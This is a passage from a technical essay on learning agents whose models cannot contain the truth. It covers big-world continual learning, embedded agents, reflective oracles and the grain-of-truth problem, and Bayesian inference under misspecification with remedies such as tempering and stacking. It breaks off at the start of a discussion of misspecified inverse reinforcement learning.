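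Bayesians often justify their rules by showing that anyone who breaks them will accept a Dutch book, a set of bets that is certain to lose money. A learner with limited time can't avoid every Dutch book, because someone who has worked out more consequences can always construct one. Garrabrant and colleagues' theory of logical induction therefore sets a weaker requirement, which protects the learner only against bettors who rely on consequences they can compute quickly.

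### Why a fixed world can seem to change

Limited memory is a problem even for an agent that can work out every consequence of what it remembers. The "big world hypothesis", named by Javed and Sutton (2024), is that the world is bigger than the agent, so the agent should keep adapting instead of settling on a final solution. *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into definitions.

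Their agent receives one observation at a time and computes each new internal state U from the previous state and the latest observation. The state may retain at most c units of information about the agent's history H, where c is what they call the agent's capacity. In symbols, I(H; U) ≤ c, where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other. The agent's error is the KL divergence between the best prediction from the full history and the best prediction from its state, averaged over an infinite future.

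In a toy world that illustrates the definitions, a traveler visits 100 towns in a fixed order, stays ten days in each, and then starts again. A coin toss for each town decided, before the journey began, whether its market would always be in the morning or in the afternoon. Every day the traveler predicts when that day's market will be and then finds out.

A traveler with 100 bits of memory learns everything in the first tour and can then stop learning. A traveler with one bit has to guess on the first day in each town, store the answer, and use it for the other nine days. Half the first-day guesses are wrong, so 5% of all predictions are wrong, and the error is 0.1 bits a day by Kumar and colleagues' measure. If this traveler stops learning and keeps one town's answer forever, about half the predictions are wrong.

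The towns never change, but the one-bit traveler always has something to learn because it has forgotten each town by the time it returns. Kumar and colleagues call an environment non-stationary for an agent if, no matter how much time passes, new observations keep providing information about the future that the agent's state lacks. The same world is therefore stationary for the traveler with 100 bits but non-stationary for the one with a single bit.

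They also prove that an agent's error is the sum of forgetting, which is the useful information it discards from its state, and implasticity, which is the useful information in new observations that it fails to absorb. Forgetting accounts for all of the one-bit traveler's error, and implasticity accounts for all of the error of the traveler who has stopped learning.

Limited capacity doesn't always make continual learning worthwhile. Kumar and colleagues note that an agent might lose nothing by ignoring new observations if every part of its history is equally informative about the future. If the traveler spent only one day in each town, they could stop learning once their memory was full, because replacing an old fact with a new one would bring no benefit.

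### Worlds that no capacity exhausts

A big world, in Kumar and colleagues' sense, is an environment in which more capacity always helps substantially. The 100 towns don't qualify, because 100 bits are enough to remove all the error. Kumar and colleagues call an environment k-complex if the lowest possible error with capacity c is proportional to 1/cᵏ, up to constant factors. If k is 1, ten times the capacity cuts the error to a tenth. If k is 1/2, the same improvement takes a hundred times the capacity, but in both cases the error never reaches zero.

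Scaling laws for language models inspired this definition. The approximation error A/N^α in the Chinchilla formula has the same form, with the number of parameters N in place of c. With Besiroglu and colleagues' estimate of about 0.35 for α, reducing this error tenfold takes about 750 times as many parameters.

Kumar and colleagues propose Rule 110 as an example of a big world because it can run any computer program, given an infinite row of cells. An agent that sees only part of the row can never learn everything that affects what it sees, because the hidden cells keep affecting the visible ones. They tested a small version, a ring of 32 cells with 16 visible, and reset the cells every 100 steps to the binary form of the next whole number. Neural networks of different widths and depths predicted the visible cells up to 16 steps ahead. Influence travels one cell per step, so after eight steps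 every visible cell can depend on hidden ones.

For the longer predictions, doubling a network's size roughly halved its error, which is close to what we would expect if k were 1. Some networks gradually lost their ability to learn, and predicting many steps ahead required a training method that pulled the weights back towards their starting values.

This test is weak evidence about worlds larger than any agent. A short program could predict every cell perfectly if it stored the rule, the current row of 32 cells, the step number and the latest starting number. The networks made errors because they saw only the current visible cells and had to learn the rule by gradient descent. Capacity in the theory also differs from network size, because it limits what the agent remembers but not how much it computes. The theory assumes the agent makes the best possible prediction from whatever it has retained.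 If the rule and starting rows are known, that prediction is perfect even with no memory of the observations. Capacity would run short only if the hidden cells supplied an unlimited amount of unpredictable information.

### An agent built from pieces of its environment

Kumar and colleagues choose the limit on the agent's capacity and impose it from outside. Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, object that such limits can be arbitrary and that the information limit is hard to measure and enforce. They instead derive a limit from the fact that the agent is part of its environment.

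The environment must be able to run any program, and the same local rule must apply everywhere in it. Conway's Game of Life meets both conditions. It is an infinite grid of cells that are each on or off, and a cell's next value depends only on its current value and those of its eight neighbors. To predict a cell two steps ahead, we need its current value and those of the 24 cells around it.

The agent is a finite group of cells within this grid. Some are its inputs, some are its outputs, and the rest hold its internal state. The environment's rule updates all of them, so running the environment also runs the agent. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that if the input cells include every non-internal cell that can affect the internal cells during one of the agent's time steps, the agent fits the usual reinforcement learning description of a system with memory that receives partial observations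 and acts on a larger world.

They then prove that every such agent is constrained. Because it has finitely many internal states, it cannot produce some sequences of inputs and outputs. An agent whose internal state consists of ten on-off cells has at most 1,024 states, so without new input its behavior starts to repeat within 1,024 steps. Such agents also can't be arbitrarily small, and they may need several environment steps for each of their own, so they generally can't observe the environment at the finest scale.

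Any finite computer has a limited number of states, whether or not it is embedded. In ordinary reinforcement learning, we can often make the agent larger than a fixed environment. But enlarging an embedded agent always leaves some behaviors too complex for it, because the environment contains the agent and can always hold something more complex. The proposition shows only that these behaviors exist, not that the agent will ever need them. An agent surrounded by an empty grid could easily be more complex than everything it observes.

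Lewandowski and colleagues also propose a goal, called interactivity, that always rewards further learning. It is the length of the shortest program for the agent's future behavior, minus the length of the shortest program that produces the same behavior when given the agent's past. An agent that always outputs 0 scores almost nothing because its future behavior is simple. An agent that outputs coin flips also scores almost nothing because its past does not help to predict them. An agent that recorded 1,000 random bits and is about to repeat them scores about 1,000. The highest possible score grows with the agent's capacity.

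No agent can calculate interactivity exactly, so the experiments used the difference between two prediction errors instead. One copy of a predictor stayed frozen while another kept learning, and the agent tried to behave in ways that the learning copy predicted much better than the frozen one. There was no outside environment, so the agent observed only its own actions, each of which was a list of 1,000 numbers.

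They compared two kinds of deep network for choosing the actions. In a deep linear network, each layer only forms weighted sums. The other kind also used ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero. The linear networks kept their scores up by producing a slowly changing wave that the learning predictor could follow. Greater width raised their scores slightly, and greater depth raised them a lot. The ReLU networks' scores collapsed, and their actions had no predictable pattern.

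These experiments are too limited to show that linear networks are better suited to big worlds in general. The networks had at most four layers and planned only ten steps ahead. Lewandowski and colleagues say that unstable training may partly explain the difference, because the method had to compute gradients through what amounted to 40 layers. They also prove that an agent with this goal does worse if it stops learning, but that follows partly from how the goal is defined. If the predictor stops learning, its two copies make the same errors and the score is zero.

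### When the world reacts to the prediction

If the environment is too large for an embedded agent to model, a larger hypothesis class could still contain the truth, even if no such agent could use it. Self-reference is a deeper obstacle because it can make realizability contradictory. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of someone mapping an unfinished road, knowing that the builders will look at the map and then build the road somewhere else. No map can be right, however detailed. Putnam's diagonal sequence defeats a predictor in the same way.

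A prediction can be correct even when people react to it. Suppose a newspaper forecasts the share q of a town that will go to the beach, and people who dislike crowds respond so that the actual share is 0.9 − 0.5q. A forecast of 0.6 is then correct. But if everyone goes when the forecast is below one half and nobody goes otherwise, every forecast is wrong, because the actual share jumps from 1 to 0 at q = 0.5 without ever equaling q.

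Rock-paper-scissors creates the second kind of problem. If Ann predicts that Bob will play rock, she plays paper. If Bob can foresee this, he plays scissors, and Ann's prediction is false. The same happens whichever move she predicts. Demski and Garrabrant point out that the contradiction arises whenever both players try to win and can predict each other better than chance.

Game theory avoids the contradiction by letting the players randomize. If both play each move with probability 1/3, each can know the other's probabilities and still have no reason to change. This is a Nash equilibrium, in which every player's strategy is a best response to the others' strategies. But assuming an equilibrium means assuming that the players start with correct beliefs, which does not explain how they could learn them.

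### The grain-of-truth problem

In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer gave conditions under which players do learn. The players repeat the same game, each knows their own payoffs, and everyone sees every move. If each player's prior gives positive probability to the strategies the others actually use, and each plays a best response to their own beliefs, play eventually comes close to a Nash equilibrium. The condition on the priors is called the grain of truth, and it is sense (d) of realizability applied to other players.

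The condition is hard to satisfy because the players' strategies depend on their priors. Each player needs a class of strategies that contains the ones the others use, and the others play best responses to their own beliefs about a similar class. The grain-of-truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that contains the best responses to priors over that same class.

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) describes a small class of strategies that works for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player chooses to cooperate or defect in each round. Every strategy in the class cooperates until some fixed round or until the other player defects, and defects from then on. The best plan against such an opponent, which is also in the class, is to cooperate until the opponent is likely to defect soon and then defect first.

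This can fail when one more strategy is added. If the class includes "tit for tat", which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move, it no longer contains the best response. The players would have to add that response, then the best response to the larger class, and so on. Leike and colleagues remark that a Bayesian agent usually needs to be more powerful than its environment, which cannot be true of both players at once.

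The same difficulty arises with the class of all computable strategies. A Bayesian player whose prior covers all of them needs an incomputable mixture, so its best response is in general also incomputable and therefore outside the class that the other player considers.

John Nachbar proved an impossibility theorem about this kind of difficulty in 1997. Roughly, in many repeated games, the players cannot all be capable of learning a varied set of strategies while also playing best responses that their opponents can learn. Before 2016, the only known classes with a grain of truth were small examples like the one above.

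### An oracle that can answer questions about itself

If two players predict each other by running programs that simulate each other, neither program ever finishes. Leike and colleagues avoid this loop with a reflective oracle, which Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano introduced in 2015. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions a program could not answer alone. A standard oracle for the halting problem can answer questions about ordinary programs but not about programs that consult it. A reflective oracle can answer questions about both.

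Each question to the oracle is whether a program T outputs 1 on a given input with probability above a number p. The oracle must answer yes if it does, and no if T outputs 0 with probability above 1 − p. In all other cases it may give either answer or choose at random. Suppose T outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.2, and otherwise runs forever. The oracle must answer yes for p below 0.3 and no for p above 0.8, but it is free to choose for p from 0.3 to 0.8.

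This freedom prevents contradictions. Consider a program that asks the oracle whether the program itself will output 1 with probability above one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle answers yes with probability q, the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − q. If q were below one half, the program would output 1 more than half the time, so the oracle would have to answer yes with certainty. If q were above one half, the oracle would have to answer no with certainty. Both cases contradict the assumed value of q, so q must be exactly one half. The program then outputs 1 with probability one half, which is the case where the oracle is allowed to answer at random.

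The solution to the grain-of-truth problem has three parts:

1. The class contains everything that a program with coin flips and access to the oracle can do. The oracle also settles what happens when a program runs forever, by treating the missing probability as if the program had given an answer. Every member of the class therefore gives proper probabilities.
2. A program with access to the oracle can compute a Bayesian mixture over this class, so the mixture is in the class too.
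3. A program with access to the oracle can also choose a best action. If two actions have expected values V₁ and V₂ between 0 and 1, it asks about a program that outputs 1 with probability (V₁ − V₂ + 1)/2. Values of 0.7 and 0.4 give 0.65, which is above one half, so the oracle answers yes and the player takes the first action. If the values are equal, the probability is exactly one half and either answer is fine.

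A Bayesian player's best response is therefore in the class that the player's prior covers. The class also contains every computable strategy, so it is very large.

The third part explains how this is compatible with the impossibility results. A player can always pick the first action in a tie, so some best response never randomizes. But a program with the oracle usually cannot tell an exact tie from a very small difference, so a best response that never randomizes is typically outside the class. The theorem guarantees a grain of truth to players who let the oracle break their ties, but not to players who break ties by a fixed rule.

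Leike and colleagues also prove that some reflective oracle is limit-computable. A program can search for it by listing all questions and assigning rounded answers to the first few. The program then runs the relevant programs for a few steps to check those answers for contradictions. Next it adds a question and refines the earlier answers, backtracking when no consistent extension exists. As with Solomonoff's predictions, each answer eventually settles, but anyone who stops the search by a computable rule loses that guarantee.

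### What a grain of truth does not provide

A grain of truth ensures that the players' predictions converge on what actually happens, but not that they find out what would have happened if they had acted differently. In matching pennies, each player shows one side of a coin. The first player wins if the sides match, and the second wins if they differ. Leike and colleagues describe two Bayesian players who do not know which game they are in. The first repeats heads, heads, tails forever, and the second always shows heads.

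The second player wins only a third of the time and could win every round by learning the pattern. But its prior gives a very high probability to the hypothesis that any departure from "always heads" leads to zero reward forever, so it never tries anything else. Play never approaches an equilibrium, even though the true environment has positive prior probability. Leike and colleagues therefore use Thompson sampling, in which players sometimes act on hypotheses drawn at random from their beliefs. These players approach an equilibrium in any computable game, even if they do not know its rules.

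*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) returns to Kalai and Lehrer's original setting, in which the players know the game. The 2016 paper had claimed that its class met their conditions, but Wyeth and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote it, say that it did not fully state or prove this, and they supply the proof. They construct a single strategy in the class that each player uses as a model of the others. For every other strategy in the class, it gives any sequence of actions at least some fixed fraction of the probability that the other strategy gives it. Play then comes close to a Nash equilibrium with probability one, and the players do not need to know that their opponents are Bayesian. Wyeth and colleagues also extend reflective oracles from two possible outputs to any finite number and show that these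 too can be limit-computable.

These results assume that all the players consult the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues acknowledge that Nash equilibria emerge naturally only insofar as it is natural to give the players a common oracle. This is a strong assumption because there are many reflective oracles, and they can give different answers to the same query.

Suppose two drivers approach each other on a narrow road, and each runs a program that uses an oracle to predict which side the other will choose, then picks the same side. "Both keep left" and "both keep right" are consistent outcomes, and the oracle's answers determine which one happens. If the drivers consult different oracles, one may keep left and the other right, because each correctly predicts what the other's program would do with the predictor's own oracle, rather than with the oracle it actually uses. In this simple case they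 could recover by learning, because "always keep right" is a computable strategy that every version of the class includes. But the theorem does not cover players with different oracles, and a strategy that depends on one oracle in a more complicated way may be missing from a class built on another.

The common oracle therefore partly replaces the equilibrium that game theorists used to assume. It selects one consistent set of answers about how everyone would behave, and all the players have access to those answers before the first move. They still have to learn which strategies their opponents are using.

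Reflective oracles also don't solve the size problem. Demski and Garrabrant note that players with such an oracle need unlimited processing power and know all the consequences of their beliefs. These players can reason consistently about others as powerful as themselves, but they could not fit inside a computable world.

### Agents that predict their own actions

The players so far predict everything except themselves. Like AIXI, each treats its own next action as a free choice and predicts how the world would respond. Demski and Garrabrant describe AIXI's environment as having a slot that the agent fits into. An agent that regards itself as part of the world needs hypotheses that also cover its own behavior. Wyeth and colleagues show that a reflective oracle can be used to construct an agent with consistent beliefs about its own policy.

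*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) builds a general framework on this idea. Each hypothesis is a "universe" that describes both the agent and its environment. The agent predicts its own actions as well as its observations and updates its beliefs on both. The paper first assumes that the prior contains a grain of truth and studies how agents with such a prior behave. It then uses reflective oracles to construct a class of universes that has this property and includes every computable universe.

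Self-prediction changes what an agent can infer from its own choices. Suppose two copies of one program play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If an agent thinks its opponent is equally likely to cooperate or defect regardless of its own choice, it expects 1.5 from cooperating and 3 from defecting, so it defects.

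Now suppose the agent considers two universes equally likely, one in which both copies cooperate and one in which both defect. Its choice is evidence about which universe it is in. It expects a payoff of 3 if it cooperates and 1 if it defects, so it cooperates. Meulemans and colleagues prove that a prior favoring short programs always creates some connection of this kind between an agent and its environment, because a universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents.

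Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is rational. Evidential decision theory recommends the action that would be the best evidence of a good outcome, and causal decision theory recommends the action with the best effects. A causal decision theorist would object that one copy's choice does not affect the other's, so each does better by defecting whatever the other does. Meulemans and colleagues take the evidential side and argue that embedded agents should use what they know about their similarity to others.

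With a grain of truth, their agents converge to what they call a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is a best response to its own beliefs. Those beliefs need not be accurate, so the result is weaker than it may sound. For example, an agent that always cooperates gets no evidence about what would happen if it defected, so its beliefs about defection can remain wrong.

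## What goes wrong when a Bayesian prior excludes the truth?

Limited computation and self-reference can leave a learner with a prior that gives the true environment no probability. The learner can still use Bayes' rule to compute a posterior (its updated probabilities), and the mixture regret bound still limits how far its log loss can exceed that of its best hypothesis. Demski and Garrabrant warn that any other guarantee can fail. The posterior may oscillate forever, the learner's probabilities may be badly calibrated, and its estimates of averages, hidden variables and causes may be wrong.

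### How belief gathers on the closest hypothesis

Suppose independent observations come from a distribution g, and the learner compares two hypotheses, p and q. Each observation y adds ln(p(y)/q(y)) to the log odds of p against q. The expected size of this step is

KL(g‖q) − KL(g‖p),

where KL(g‖q) is the KL divergence of q from the truth and KL(g‖p) is that of p. Over n observations, the log odds drift by about n times this difference, so the odds grow exponentially in favor of the hypothesis with the lower divergence.

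The table applies this to a fair coin. The divergences are in nats, the unit of log loss for natural logarithms (one nat is about 1.44 bits). The last column assumes that the learner starts with equal probabilities and sees exactly 50 heads in 100 flips.

| Hypotheses for the probability of heads | Divergences from the truth | Drift per flip | Odds for the first hypothesis after 100 flips |
|---|---|---|---|
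| 0.5 and 0.6 | 0 and 0.020 | 0.020 | 7.7 to 1 |
| 0.7 and 0.2 | 0.087 and 0.223 | 0.136 | 800,000 to 1 |
| 0.9 and 0.95 | 0.511 and 0.830 | 0.320 | 75 trillion to 1 |

The learner whose hypotheses include the truth is the least confident of the three. The most confident one is almost certain that the coin lands heads 90% of the time. Its confidence depends only on the difference between the two divergences, so we can't infer from it how large they are.

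Checking the hypothesis directly against the data would expose the error, because a coin with a 90% chance of heads has a probability of about 5 × 10⁻²⁴ of giving exactly 50 heads in 100 flips. Bayes' rule only compares the hypotheses with each other, so it doesn't include this check.

Robert Berk proved a general version of this result in 1966. Under regularity conditions, the posterior concentrates on the hypotheses with the lowest KL divergence from the truth. When the model contains the truth, that divergence is zero and the result is ordinary Bayesian consistency. Otherwise, more data make the learner more confident in the closest hypothesis, which stays just as far from the truth. Jewson contrasts this with a badly chosen prior in a model with finitely many parameters, where the prior's influence fades as data accumulate.

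### When two hypotheses are equally close

Now suppose the coin is fair and the hypotheses are 0.25 and 0.75. Both have a divergence of 0.144 nats, so the drift is zero. Each head adds ln 3 to the log odds in favor of 0.75, and each tail subtracts ln 3. The log odds are therefore a random walk with a standard deviation of √n × ln 3 after n flips, or about 110 after 10,000 flips.

Berk's theorem ensures only that the posterior concentrates on the set of closest hypotheses, which here contains both. But at any given time the learner is usually almost certain of one of them, even though the two are equally good. After 10,000 flips, there is a 96% chance that one hypothesis has a posterior probability above 99%. If there have been 100 more heads than tails, which is one standard deviation, the odds in favor of 0.75 are 3¹⁰⁰ to 1, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷ to 1.

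A random walk of this kind returns to zero infinitely often with probability one, so the learner never stops switching which hypothesis it favors. The switches become rarer over time, averaging about 40 in the first 10,000 flips and 400 in the first million.

Before the first flip, the learner gives each hypothesis a probability of one half, so it correctly predicts heads with probability one half. Updating then pushes the prediction towards 0.25 or 0.75. The learner loses about 0.14 nats a flip more than someone who knows the coin is fair, or about 1,400 nats over 10,000 flips. A forecaster who kept using the even mixture would have no excess loss. Bayes' rule doesn't keep the mixture because each hypothesis assigns the coin a single fixed bias, and neither bias is 0.5.

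Exact ties are rare, but near-ties cause similar trouble for a while. In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) consider a coin that lands heads with probability 0.6 and a learner whose only hypotheses are 0.2 and 0.8. The posterior eventually settles on 0.8, which is closer, but after 50 flips it still fails to favor 0.8 about 10% of the time. If the true probability were 0.8, this would happen less than once in 10,000 times. The learner soon recovers when there are only two hypotheses, but a large model contains many bad ones, so the chance that at least one is temporarily ahead is much higher.

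### Why credible intervals lose their coverage

A 95% credible interval contains 95% of the learner's posterior probability. A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure whose intervals contain the true value in 95% of repeated samples. If a model with a fixed number of parameters is correct, the two agree in large samples under standard conditions, by the Bernstein–von Mises theorem. The learner's stated uncertainty then matches how much the estimate would vary from sample to sample.

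If the model is wrong, the best we can hope to estimate is θ*, the parameter value with the lowest KL divergence from the truth. The posterior and the maximum likelihood estimate both settle around θ*, but with different spreads. For n observations, the two covariance matrices are approximately

- posterior: H⁻¹/n
- estimate over repeated samples: H⁻¹JH⁻¹/n

where H is the expected matrix of second derivatives of the log loss at θ*, and J is the covariance matrix of its first derivatives. Statisticians call the second expression the sandwich covariance. In a correct model H = J, so the two expressions are equal.

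In *Comparing Misspecified Models with Big Data*, Li, Mallick and colleagues (2025) credit the sandwich result to White (1982) and the posterior result to Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012). They point out that the large-sample formula for the posterior is the same whether the model is right or wrong. The width of a credible interval therefore doesn't show whether the model is wrong.

Suppose an analyst estimates a mean using a normal model with a variance of 1, but the data have a variance of 4. Then H = 1 and J = 4. The posterior variance is 1/n, but the sample mean has a variance of 4/n, so the analyst's 95% intervals are half as wide as they should be and contain the true mean only 67% of the time. More data shrink the intervals and the estimate's error at the same rate, so the coverage stays at 67%. If the data had a variance of 0.25, the intervals would be too wide and would contain the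 mean more than 99.9% of the time.

In this example, θ* is the true mean, so correcting the interval's width is enough. In the earlier braking-distance example, θ* was the best straight line through a curve, so even an interval with perfect coverage of that line's slope would not describe the curve.

### A regression that Bayes gets wrong

Berk's theorem might suggest that a Bayesian will soon predict about as well as the best hypothesis in the model. Grünwald and van Ommen tested this with linear regression. The learner had 50 inputs and averaged over 51 models. Model p used only the first p inputs, and every model assumed normal noise with the same variance everywhere. The priors were standard, with normally distributed coefficients and model probabilities that fell slowly as p increased.

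A fair coin toss determined how each data point arose:

- On heads, all the inputs and the output were zero. The researchers called these the easy points.
- On tails, the inputs were independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The output was 0.1 times the sum of the first four inputs, plus noise with a variance of 1/20.

The only false assumption was that the noise had the same variance everywhere. Model 4 contained the true regression function. With its noise variance set to 1/40, it was also the closest distribution to the truth in KL divergence, and its expected squared error was 1/40, the lowest possible. A control experiment used no easy points and a noise variance of 1/40 throughout, which made the model correct.

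In the control experiment, Bayes did very well. But with the easy points, its squared error, averaged over 30 runs, was about three times the best possible until the sample reached 100 points. Always predicting zero would have done better, with an expected error of 0.045, or 1.8 times the best. The posterior favored models with too many inputs, and the learner was overconfident about the accuracy of its predictions.

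Bayesian inference eventually recovered, but took much longer when the researchers included models with up to 100 inputs. In the control experiment, the extra models made almost no difference. Grünwald and van Ommen infer that Bayesian inference might never recover with infinitely many inputs, which their experiments suggest but do not prove. Grünwald and Langford had proved in 2007 that it can fail permanently in a more artificial classification problem.

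The easy points do a surprising amount of damage, even though they lie exactly on the line that the learner should find. This happens because a mixture of many lines can imitate the changing noise, which no single line in the model can do. When all the inputs are zero, the lines give nearly the same prediction, so the mixture's prediction has a small variance. Elsewhere, the lines' predictions differ and the variance is larger. The mixture can therefore have a low log loss even though the lines in it have poor coefficients.

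For a single hypothesis, low log loss does imply low squared error. If a hypothesis has a noise variance of σ², its expected log loss is

(expected squared error)/(2σ²) + ½ ln(2πσ²).

For a fixed σ², log loss and squared error rise and fall together, but this formula does not hold for mixtures. The regret bound here limits the Bayesian mixture's extra log loss to about 3 ln n nats plus a constant, and the learner met that bound while its squared error remained high. The posterior in the regression stayed on a mixture that was good for log loss but bad for the task, whereas in the coin example it moved away from a mixture that was better than either hypothesis.

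Grünwald and van Ommen conclude that this kind of failure cannot occur if the model is convex, meaning it contains every mixture of its own distributions. Making the two-hypothesis coin model convex only requires adding the biases between the two hypotheses. Making normal regression convex would require noise distributions that mix any number of normal components, which they consider impractical.

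The failure also occurred with other kinds of inputs and with most other priors, though it was weaker when the easy points were only close to zero. A prior recommended by Raftery and colleagues worked well until the researchers increased the share of easy points. Some common alternatives to Bayes, including several forms of cross-validation, also had serious problems with these data. But the researchers call their setup "evilly chosen" and say that further study is needed to find out whether anything similar happens with real data. The experiment therefore shows that a standard Bayesian method can fail badly when one ordinary assumption is false, but not how often this happens.

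### What does Bayes' rule optimize when no hypothesis is true?

If every hypothesis is false, a posterior probability cannot be a sensible degree of belief that a hypothesis is true. Jewson's review gives another interpretation, which he credits mainly to Bissiri and colleagues. Among all probability distributions q over the hypotheses, the posterior is the one that minimizes

(average log loss on the data of a hypothesis drawn from q) + KL(q‖prior).

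The sum equals KL(q‖posterior) plus a term that does not depend on q, so it is smallest when q is the posterior. In the original sum, the first part rewards fit to the data and the second penalizes moving away from the prior, and neither part requires any hypothesis to be true.

This interpretation justifies Bayes' rule only for someone who accepts both parts of the sum, the log loss and the KL penalty. The argument for log loss is that it is the only proper scoring rule (one that the true probabilities minimize on average) that depends solely on the probability the model gave to what happened. The argument for the KL penalty is that it makes updating on the data in two batches give the same result as updating on all of it at once.

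The sum also explains the behavior in the tie. Its first part is the average of the hypotheses' separate scores, so it does not reflect that 0.25 and 0.75 predict better together than either does alone.

### Tempering the likelihood

Most proposed remedies change one part of that sum. The simplest gives the data less weight by raising the likelihood to a power w, which statisticians call the learning rate:

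posterior ∝ prior × likelihood^w.

With w = 1 this is Bayes' rule, and with w = 0 the data never change the prior. Other values of w give a tempered posterior, one kind of generalized posterior. In the example where the data had four times the assumed variance, w = 1/4 increases the posterior variance from 1/n to 4/n and restores the 95% coverage.

Choosing w is difficult. Jewson describes several methods with different goals. Some are designed to match the coverage of confidence intervals, for example, while Grünwald's SafeBayes algorithm is designed for low prediction error. SafeBayes tests a list of values for w. For each value, it goes through the data in order, draws a hypothesis from the tempered posterior based on the earlier points, and calculates that hypothesis's expected log loss on the next point. It then chooses the value with the lowest total loss.

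SafeBayes scores individual hypotheses rather than their mixture. In the regression experiment, this revealed poor lines despite the mixture's low log loss. Choosing w by the mixture's log loss, as ordinary Bayesian reasoning would suggest, tends to give a value close to 1 and does not help.

Since half the points in the experiment provided little information, a good method should need about twice as many points as in the control experiment. SafeBayes achieved this, and it was only slightly worse than Bayes when the model was correct. The theory behind it is less complete, because Grünwald's proof that the method finds the best distribution applies to an average of all the posteriors so far. The proof also requires a limit on how much the probabilities from different hypotheses can differ, which normal regression models do not have.

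Jewson notes that a single learning rate w cannot in general match the sandwich covariance for every parameter. Suppose a model has two unknown means and assumes a variance of 1 for both, but the true variances are 4 and 0.25. Intervals of the right width require w = 1/4 for the first mean and w = 4 for the second. Using w = 1/4 for both makes the second mean's intervals four times as wide as they should be, and using w = 4 makes the first mean's intervals a quarter of the right width. Other methods can match the sandwich covariance for every parameter by adjusting the curvature of the log-likelihood separately in each direction.

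A fixed learning rate also leaves θ* unchanged, so the learner still ends up at the same closest hypothesis. It does not stop the oscillation in the coin example either. With w = 0.01, the standard deviation of the log odds is only 1.1 after 10,000 flips, but it grows to 11 after a million.

Miller and Dunson's coarsened posteriors deal with this by reducing the learning rate w as data accumulate. They condition on the model having produced data close to what we observed, instead of exactly those data. In a common version, this roughly amounts to setting w = α/(α + n), where a smaller α allows for a larger error in the model. With α = 100, the standard deviation of the log odds is about 1.1 after 10,000 flips and 0.11 after a million, so the learner's prediction returns to one half. But the posterior never becomes more precise than 100 observations would normally make it, even if the model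 is correct.

### Changing the loss

A different remedy is to replace log loss, which can give rare observations a lot of influence. If a hypothesis gives an event a probability close to zero and the event happens, the loss is enormous. Suppose 99% of an instrument's readings come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, but the other 1% are stuck at 100. The closest normal distribution in KL divergence has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of about 10, which describes neither the good readings nor the bad ones.

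We can replace the log loss in the sum that Bayes' rule minimizes with another loss function. The distribution that minimizes the new sum, called a Gibbs posterior, is proportional to the prior times e^(−loss). With absolute error, the posterior gathers around the median of the readings, 0.013. Jewson reviews many other choices, including misclassification error for yes-or-no predictions and several alternatives to KL divergence that limit the influence of outliers. A more traditional approach keeps Bayes' rule but uses a model with heavier tails, which gives extreme readings a higher probability.

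The right loss depends on what the estimate is for. The median is a good choice if the stuck readings are faults. But if the numbers are insurance claims, the insurer has to pay the rare large ones, and it would go bankrupt if it set premiums using the median. If the original model was right and the data are normal, the median also needs about 57% more observations than the mean to be equally accurate.

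Replacing log loss with another loss does not correct the uncertainty. The scale of log loss is set by the requirement that probabilities add up to one, but other losses have no natural scale. For example, measuring absolute error in millimeters instead of meters multiplies the loss by 1,000, which leaves the best estimate the same but makes the posterior about 32 times narrower. The analyst therefore has to choose a learning rate again, and a single learning rate has the same limits as before.

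### Combining models that nobody believes

Statisticians sometimes know from the start that none of their models is true. Bernardo and Smith named this situation M-open in 1994. Posterior probabilities for the models are then hard to interpret, but we can still ask which combination of models predicts best.

David Wolpert proposed stacking, a method for combining the predictions of several models, in 1992, and Yao and colleagues adapted it to Bayesian predictive distributions in 2018. Unlike Bayes' rule, which scores each model separately, stacking chooses the model weights that minimize the loss of the combined prediction on data the models have not seen.

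Suppose our fair coin gives 5,050 heads in 10,000 flips. Bayes' rule favors the 0.75 hypothesis over the 0.25 hypothesis by 3¹⁰⁰ to 1. Stacking gives the 0.75 hypothesis a weight of 0.51, because 0.51 × 0.75 + 0.49 × 0.25 = 0.505, the observed frequency. The stacked prediction is close to the true probability of 0.5, and it does not oscillate.

The stacking weights are not probabilities that the models are true, and no choice of weights can match a truth outside the range of the mixtures. If the coin landed heads 90% of the time, the best weight on the 0.75 hypothesis would be 1, and the prediction would still be too low. Stacking can also overfit small samples. After a single head, it gives the 0.75 hypothesis all the weight, while Bayes' rule gives it a probability of 75%.

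The loss function still matters. In the regression experiment, the Bayesian mixture already had a low log loss, so choosing weights by log loss would not necessarily have improved its squared error. Similarly, when Grünwald and van Ommen used cross-validation to choose the learning rate, cross-validation worked well with squared error but "behaved terribly" with log loss.

### Inferring preferences with the wrong model of choice

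In all these examples, we can detect a bad model by comparing its predictions with new data. This may be impossible when the learner is inferring something it cannot observe. For example, inverse reinforcement learning methods infer what a person wants from what they do. They represent the person's preferences as a reward function, which assigns a number to each step from one state of the world to the next, and the person's behavior as a policy, which gives the probability of each action in each state. To infer the reward function from the policy, an algorithm needs a model of how people choose.

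A common model, Boltzmann rationality, assumes that the probability of an action is proportional to e^(βQ). Q is the total reward the person can expect after taking the action, with future rewards discounted by a factor γ for each step of delay. The temperature parameter β sets how consistently the person chooses the best action.

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked which errors in such a model are harmless. They assumed unlimited data and considered only behavior that the wrong model can reproduce exactly. Their results therefore apply to any algorithm that fits the behavior, Bayesian or not. For an algorithm that assumes Boltzmann rationality, they proved two exact conditions:

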